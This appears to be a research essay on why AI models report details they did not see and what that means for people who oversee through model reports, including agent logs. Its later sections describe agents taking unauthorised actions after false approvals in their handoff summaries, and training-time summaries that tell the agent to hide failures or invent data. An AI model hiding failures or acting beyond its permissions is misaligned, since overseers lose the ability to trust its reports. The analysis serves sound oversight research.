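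The second model makes mistakes too. FaithJudge judges whole summaries, but its error rates show the likely trade-off. It catches 81% of faulty summaries (those with unwanted content) and wrongly flags 13% of faithful ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 summaries are faulty. FaithJudge would flag 81 of those and 117 of the other 900, so 59% of its warnings would be false alarms. Of the 802 summaries it passed, 19 (2.4%) would be faulty, down from 10% before checking. Checking claims separately can produce more false alarms. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims, it will reject at least one claim in 18% of faithful ten-claim summaries.

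Details added from learned associations may be the hardest for a checker to catch, because a language model that has learned which drug usually goes with a diagnosis may accept that drug without finding it in the notes. FaithJudge missed most of the summaries with benign additions. One remedy is to make the checker quote the words that support each claim and treat the claim as unsupported if it can't.

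An instruction to stay within the source isn't enough on its own, as Vectara's results from late 2025 showed.

### Removing an association or hiding it

Contrastive decoding and attention reweighting leave the model's learned associations unchanged and are meant to outweigh them at each word. Damping selected blocks and COAD's use of detector estimates also work this way, although COAD adds a fine-tuned copy of the model. A detector or a claim check also leaves the associations unchanged, but removes some of the resulting errors from the text. This can be enough for a reader who needs only an accurate caption, but the errors will return if the developer turns the check off or if the object isn't in the detector's vocabulary.

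HII-DPO is the best candidate for weakening the association itself, because it changes the model and the effect carries over to photographs that weren't in its training data. Obliviate also changes the model, but only in the output layer, where training may only compensate for a bias that arises in earlier layers. With both methods, part of the improvement could come from the model naming fewer objects in general.

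Researchers could separate the two effects by showing the trained model the same bare counter in a kitchen and in an office. If training had removed the association, the model would report a sink equally rarely in both. If the model had only become more reluctant to report a sink, both rates would fall, but it would still report one more often in the kitchen. Researchers should also include photographs of kitchens with a sink, to check that the model still reports it.

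No experiment with these image methods used a leading commercial model. The newest models tested were small open ones such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, both from 2025. Outsiders usually can't apply the decoding, attention or training methods to a closed model, because these require access to its logits, internal states or weights. They can still use detector checks and claim checks, which need only the finished text and the original evidence. But a check that helps a weak model could make a strong one worse. If a model already invents very few objects, a detector that rejects one real object in ten will remove more true statements than false ones.

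## What follows for people who oversee through model reports?

Suppose a company has 1,000 machines, 50 of which lack a safety guard. A model inspects a photograph of each machine. It reports a guard on 99% of the machines that have one and on 40% of those that don't. (These numbers are illustrative.) The model is right for 97% of the machines, but it misses 20 of the 50 that the company needs to find.

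The 97% accuracy doesn't show this because missing guards are rare. A program that reported a guard on every machine without checking would be 95% accurate. If only five machines lacked a guard, the model's accuracy would rise to almost 99%, although it would still miss 40% of those machines.

Errors of this kind also tend to go uncorrected. When the model reports a guard that isn't there, the report looks like all the others, so nobody visits the machine and discovers the mistake, as someone would if the model had wrongly reported a guard missing. The 40% is plausible. In the test by Guo and colleagues that removed essential parts from pictures, ten models gave wrong answers for 25% to 56% of the missing parts.

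### Would a second model catch the misses?

The company could send every photograph to a second model with the same error rates, and visit any machine on which either model reports a missing guard. If the two models' errors were independent, both would miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the missing guards, or 8 of the 50. If they had learned the same association and failed on the same photographs, all 20 misses would remain. For a correlation r between their misses, the share that both overlook is

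0.4² + r × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.16 + 0.24r.

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) measured such correlations for 17 vision-language models on general questions about images. They averaged 0.67 between models from the same family, which share a design and much of their training, and 0.53 between models from different families. The table shows what these correlations would mean for the 50 missing guards.

| Second model | Correlation | Missing guards that both models overlook |
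|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 8 |
| Different family | 0.53 | 14 |
| Same family | 0.67 | 16 |
| Identical errors | 1 | 20 |

Bugaud calculated that the 17 models together were equivalent to only 2.5 to 3.6 independent ones. Shared associations explain only part of this, because some questions are hard for every model.

*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) gives more direct evidence about invented objects. It searched billions of web images for pictures in which a model reported an absent object. Many showed things that usually accompany the object, such as sheet music when the model reported a cello. Other models made the same error on 11% to 60% of these pictures, depending on the model, whereas models typically report about 4% of the absent objects in the POPE benchmark. The models' errors are therefore far from independent, but checking with most of the other models would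 still have caught more than half of them.

Models that are wrong also tend to agree on the wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random, and more accurate models agreed more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the figure was 87%, and a majority vote of 15 models was right less often (84.3%) than the best single model (90.5%). Some of this agreement would occur without any shared training, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by using other models' answers to estimate how often two wrong answers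 would match anyway. Whatever the cause, an overseer who treats agreement as confirmation can be misled.

A different kind of system may fail on different cases. Guo and colleagues found that an object detector at its usual setting seldom reported a part that had been removed, though it also missed some parts that were present. But showing the models a detector's result didn't help much. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that a simulated detector hadn't found the part, its accuracy rose only from 57.6% to 64.4%. The simulated result came with a low confidence score, which the model may have read as weak evidence. The company would do better to send a person whenever the model and the detector disagree than to let the model decide.

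### How people treat model reports

Blind and low-vision people already rely on model reports about things they can't check by eye. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 20 of them used an app based on GPT-4o for two weeks. The app's initial descriptions were very accurate (2.9 out of 3), but 22.2% of its answers to follow-up questions were wrong. Some errors, such as a wrong medication dose, were hard to notice. Participants still rated the app's trustworthiness 3.76 out of 5. Many errors were probably misread text, so the study is better evidence about trust than about learned associations.

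In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) asked 15 blind and low-vision people to point out unreliable claims. When given a single description, participants flagged an average of 0.53 claims per image and rated its reliability 5.78 out of 7. When given a summary of where nine descriptions from three models agreed and disagreed, they flagged 2.62 claims and rated reliability 3.93. Flagged claims increased partly because nine descriptions contain more errors than one.

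Participants most often became suspicious of a single description because it lacked detail, but when they had several, they relied almost entirely on inconsistencies. Neither sign reveals an invented detail that suits the scene, because it makes the description fuller and models with the same association will agree on it. Chen and colleagues also cite research in which blind users recognised an error because the object didn't fit, such as an accordion in a kitchen, but an invented sink would not have aroused suspicion.

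People who can see the evidence also follow wrong reports. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. Each suggestion was a single rating, and the first ten were all right, which encouraged trust. A general warning may not help much. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable.

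In interviews and surveys, people describe themselves as more selective. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) studied 192 users and found that experience of false answers made them adjust their trust to the stakes and the subject, rather than distrust everything. This is sensible, but it protects them only when they can tell which reports are risky.

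### Reports about other AI systems

Overseers also use language models to summarise what AI agents have done, because the logs can be too long to read. A summary can make an unusual run look routine. In an example from *FECT* (2025), a model was asked what a customer had called about and answered that the call was about "the management system", although the transcript contained only a voicemail. An overseer who asks "How did the agent test its change?" invites the same mistake if the agent never tested it.

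Agents also write handoff summaries for themselves when their history gets too long, then discard most of the history and continue from the summary. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, compared such summaries with a record of what the agent was allowed to do. On new tasks, 1.2% of the summaries from one small open model and 2.4% from another contained a restriction that the record didn't support. Unsupported approvals appeared in 0.1% of the first model's summaries and 1.3% of the second's. One summary included a colleague's approval of a change, but not his later withdrawal of it. These rates are probably too low, because Chu's AI readers examined only summaries that a simple program had flagged.

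False approvals affected what the agents did next. When Chu replaced them with neutral text, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48. The main planned test found no clear effect for unsupported restrictions.

Only some of these errors look like association. Many of the false approvals followed a withdrawn approval or a remark by someone without authority, so the agent may have misread the record. In the first set of tasks, most of the invented restrictions concerned publishing to an internal wiki, which the record allowed without approval. An agent might well expect that step to need approval, especially since the prompt included the sentence "Some actions need approval." When Chu replaced that sentence with one explaining where requirements come from, the share of summaries with unsupported restrictions fell from 5.0% to 1.8%, and on new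 tasks it fell from 1.8% to 0.3%.

Some researchers try to avoid relying on a model's own reports by translating its internal states into words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to answer questions about another model's internal states. In a natural language autoencoder, one model describes an internal state in words, and another tries to reconstruct the state from that description.

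Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four autoencoders released by Anthropic. They compared each description with the text that the inspected model had been reading. Between 76% and 93% of the claims contradicted the text or had no support in it. For example, one text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but an autoencoder's description gave "Kristopher Ellis" and two other wrong names. The descriptions were still informative, since another model using them alone correctly answered 79% to 86% of questions about the text's topic, grammar and other features. An unsupported claim also isn't always false, because an internal state may represent something the model expects but hasn't read.

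The training reward may explain the wrong names. The reward depends on how well the second model reconstructs the internal state, not on whether each claim is true. "Kristopher Ellis" might help reconstruction by conveying that the text gives a man's full name. When Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders for three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

Asking oracles how confident they are doesn't solve the problem. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that oracles' stated confidence was useless, though agreement among twenty sampled answers was informative. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that an oracle may also fail to report a concept that the internal state contains. An auditor therefore can't conclude that there was no deception just because the oracle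 didn't mention any.

### False reports and intent to deceive

A false report alone doesn't show that a model lied, since association or a training reward that doesn't depend on accuracy can also produce one. These causes need different remedies. A clearer prompt reduced the invented restrictions in Chu's experiment, but it would be a poor safeguard against a model that conceals its failures.

Chu cites an OpenAI report that shows signs of more serious behaviour. It describes handoff summaries, written during training, that contained instructions to hide failures or to invent missing data without disclosing it. OpenAI flagged 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's. An instruction to hide a failure is much stronger evidence of intent than a false statement alone.

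How much a false report counts against a model depends partly on how often honest models make the same error. Suppose that one model in 100 deceives its overseers, and that in a certain kind of case a deceptive model gives a false report 30% of the time, while an honest model does so 3% of the time because of association. One false report then raises the probability of deception from 1% to about 9%. Three would raise it to 91% if they were independent. But if the reports are about three photographs of the same type of machine, the same association may cause all three errors, and the second and third reports would then add little evidence of deception.

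An honesty test that counts every false report as a lie will underrate the honesty of models with strong associations. It may also overrate the honesty of a deceptive model that perceives accurately and lies only when the stakes are high. Excusing every false report as confabulation would be just as mistaken. Cases where a command normally fails and its output is missing can help evaluators tell the two apart.

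### Human inspectors as the alternative

People aren't a perfect standard. They remember words that fit a list but weren't on it, and experts overlook things they aren't looking for. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. About 83% failed to notice an image of a gorilla in the last scan, although it was 48 times the size of an average nodule. *Evolving and Novel Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Imaging* cites research that found clinically significant errors in 27.2% of the reports people wrote on operative procedures.

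Models already come close to experts in some routine work. The systematic review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* includes a large comparison of chest X-ray reports. Reviewers accepted 70.5% of the AI reports and 73.3% of the radiologists' reports. They identified missed findings in 18.5% of the AI reports and 17.8% of the radiologists', and false findings in 11.3% and 9.7%, respectively. These averages don't show how the two compare on rare findings, where learned associations should do the most harm.

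Models could also make fewer errors than people and still be riskier as a group if they tend to make the same ones. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If inspections show a similar pattern, ten copies of a model, or several similar models, may all overlook the same machine, whereas ten human inspectors will overlook different ones.

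### Tests and report formats

The easiest test is to withhold the evidence. If a model describes a machine when the photograph is blank or missing, as leading models of 2025 often did with other images, the company knows that a fluent report doesn't prove the model saw anything. A harder test is to give the model a real image that doesn't contain enough information. According to sciencenews.dk's *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*, researchers tested assistive models this way to find out whether the models would decline to answer.

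Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred only the part of the image that a question was about. The answer probabilities hardly changed for 40% to 97% of questions, depending on the model and benchmark, and different models tended to be insensitive to the same images. Insensitivity isn't always a fault, because the rest of the image may be enough to answer the question. Its link with errors also varied. On POPE, Qwen3-VL got 10.5% of the questions in its least sensitive fifth wrong and none in its most sensitive fifth, but on another benchmark it made more errors in the most sensitive fifth. Blurring can therefore help people choose which reports to check, but it doesn't show which are false. A model can also pass all these tests and still report a guard that isn't there, if it recognises the machine from the photograph and assumes that the guard is fitted.

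The company can measure the miss rate directly by planting anomalies. A random sample of 100 machines would include only about five without a guard, too few to estimate the miss rate. If the company photographed 50 machines with their guards taken off, it could estimate a miss rate of 40% to within about 14 percentage points. Guo and colleagues' models did so well on unedited pictures that a test on those alone would have made them look reliable. Real anomalies are better than ones edited into pictures, because editing can leave traces.

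Reports could also separate what the model observed from what it inferred. But the model has to apply these labels itself, and it may be confident about a guard it has only inferred. A "hard to see" option seems useful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often chose it for the parts that Guo and colleagues had removed. A person who checked every part that the model didn't call clearly visible would have found 84% of the missing ones, nearly twice as many as the model reported missing. It's unclear how many unnecessary checks this would involve, because the published results don't show how often the models chose "hard to see" for parts that were present.

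Linking each statement to a photograph or a line in a log makes checking faster, but the mammography experiment suggests that access to the evidence isn't enough, because radiologists followed wrong suggestions even with the images in front of them. Looking at the evidence before reading the model's statement would probably help, though that experiment didn't test this. Models can have a similar problem. When Chu added the true permissions to a summary with a planted false approval, the permissions only partly overrode the approval.

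The remaining option is for people to check the machines themselves. In the example, the model reports a guard on about 960 machines, and 20 of those reports are false. An inspector who visited 50 of these machines at random would have a 34% chance of finding nothing wrong. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing guard, she would have to visit more than 130.

Random checks are therefore a slow way to find the remaining cases, but the model still helps. If the company can afford only 100 visits and has no model, it will find about five missing guards. With the model, it can spend about 40 visits on the machines reported as unguarded and find 30. The other 60 visits, to machines that the model passed, will find about one more. That leaves 19 machines without a guard, compared with 45. But the model would make things worse if the company's inspectors used to visit all 1,000 machines,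 overlooked fewer than 19 missing guards, and stopped visiting them all because the model was 97% accurate.
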